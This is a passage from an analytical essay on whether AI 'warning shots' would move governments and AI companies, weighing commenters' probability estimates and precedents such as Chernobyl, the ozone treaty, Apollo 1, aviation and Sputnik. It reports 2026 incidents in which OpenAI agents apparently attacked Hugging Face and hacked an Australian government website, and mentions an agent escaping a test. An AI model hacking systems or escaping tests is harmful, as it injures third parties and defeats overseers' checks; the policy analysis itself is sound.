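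Advocates may hardly have tried to get gain-of-function research banned. One commenter asked how much effective altruists, the people Soares was mainly addressing, had invested in a ban, and nobody in the discussion named a dedicated campaign. If so, the absence of a ban is weak evidence of how governments respond to organised pressure. A commenter called Vaniver thought that not trying would itself be a bad sign for AI policy. But Lawrence Chan had already observed that far more effective altruists were working on AI policy than on pandemics, and AI safety now has much more money than it had in 2022. The objection that advocates hardly tried weakens the case for despair, but it doesn't show that a well-funded campaign would win.

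Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, questioned whether governments were the right audience at all. They expected a warning shot to work mainly by persuading AI companies to take safety more seriously. Two other commenters tried to put numbers on the benefit:

| Guess | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning shot | Under 10% | 75% |
| Chance that it prompts a suitable response | 80% | 50% × 35% |
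| Chance that the response is enough | 70% | 5% |
| Chance of success if a warning shot occurs | 56% | 0.9% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. The estimates differ partly because Lifland counted only futures that would otherwise end in disaster, while Larsen included some that might have gone well anyway. Larsen also expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment research after a warning shot. A temporary pause in training would not confirm his forecast, which was for a lasting shift of staff and computing power.

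### What international agreements have needed

Governments can fund a national institute on their own, but limiting a technology that several countries are developing takes cooperation. Past warning shots have led to international agreements mainly when five conditions held:

- An existing body had the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- People could tell what had caused the harm.
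- The harm crossed borders.
- The main governments had compatible interests.
- A workable remedy was available.

Three Mile Island harmed no other country and produced no treaty. Chernobyl met the conditions for international agreement well enough that countries adopted two conventions within five months. The ozone hole also met them, helped by the United Nations Environment Programme, which had already done preparatory work, and by DuPont, a leading producer of the chemicals responsible, which stopped opposing limits once it had profitable substitutes. COVID-19 spread worldwide, but its disputed origin and the rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder.

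By these standards, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a weak basis for a treaty. Investigators could identify OpenAI's agents as the cause, and another OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website, which showed that harm could cross borders. But the international network of AI institutes has no power over companies, and in September Trump asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. Governments can require incident reports and tests, but they have no proven way to control advanced AI.

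The five conditions overlap, and they come from a handful of famous cases, so they are a checklist rather than a formula. They also concern treaties rather than budgets, and a government can raise a budget without waiting for others, as Britain did for its institute.

### Aviation or Sputnik

Aviation resembles AI more closely than epidemics do in one important way, because aircraft fly every day and accidents keep happening. The industry therefore can't forget about accidents entirely, and investigators always have something to study. One commenter on Elmore's essay argues that AI accidents are valuable mainly because engineers can examine real failures in detail, as the NTSB does after a crash, and that research without such cases is limited.

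Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can learn in this way yet. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. They could correct these faults because they understood the spacecraft's parts. An AI company can retrain a model to misbehave less often without knowing what went wrong inside it. Investigators can still find out how an agent escaped a test or which safeguards failed. This is useful, but an engineer would want a fuller explanation.

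Commercial incentives differ as well. In the 1950s most Americans were unwilling to fly, so manufacturers and airlines had to make flying safer to win customers. The victims of an AI agent may never have used its developer's products, and the developer's customers may stay even if the agent hacks someone else. Liability or regulation would have to put the pressure on AI developers that passengers put on airlines.

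Sputnik is a closer precedent for ChatGPT's release than an epidemic is, because both led to far more spending on the technology than on reducing its dangers. A rival can keep a funding boom going for years, as the Soviet Union did for NASA until the agency's budget peaked in 1966, but it also makes restraint look like giving up. The July attack has more in common with an aircraft accident. Whether governments treat it as one depends partly on whether they fear falling behind China more than they fear another accident.

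### The evidence from 2026 so far

The incidents of 2026 support the idea that AI shocks may come in quick succession. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious ones in July, and another came to light in September. Attention lasted at least until the end of October, when the British Budget added money for the AI Security Institute. But a few months is too short a time to tell whether attention is accumulating or wearing off.

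The spending so far fits Beckstead's argument about over-specific reactions fairly well. Most of the British package pays for defences against particular threats rather than for testing models. The spending also supports Elmore's view that a disaster helps only if people have done the groundwork to understand it. Britain already had an institute that could use the money and supporters who were asking for it.

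There is less evidence that governments will restrain the companies. One participant in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a forum discussion from when the first government AI institutes were being founded, complained that governments were setting up measurement bodies but "nothing actually concrete has happened". That is no longer true everywhere, since the European Union has gained the power to fine developers. In the United States, the main response to the July attack is still a voluntary accord.

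Private funding is a poor measure of the July shock's effect, because Coefficient Giving began expanding before the attack. The next comparable incident will be a better test of habituation. If it receives much less coverage and prompts no new money or rules, the model that assumes equal shocks will look too optimistic, even if incidents are becoming more frequent.
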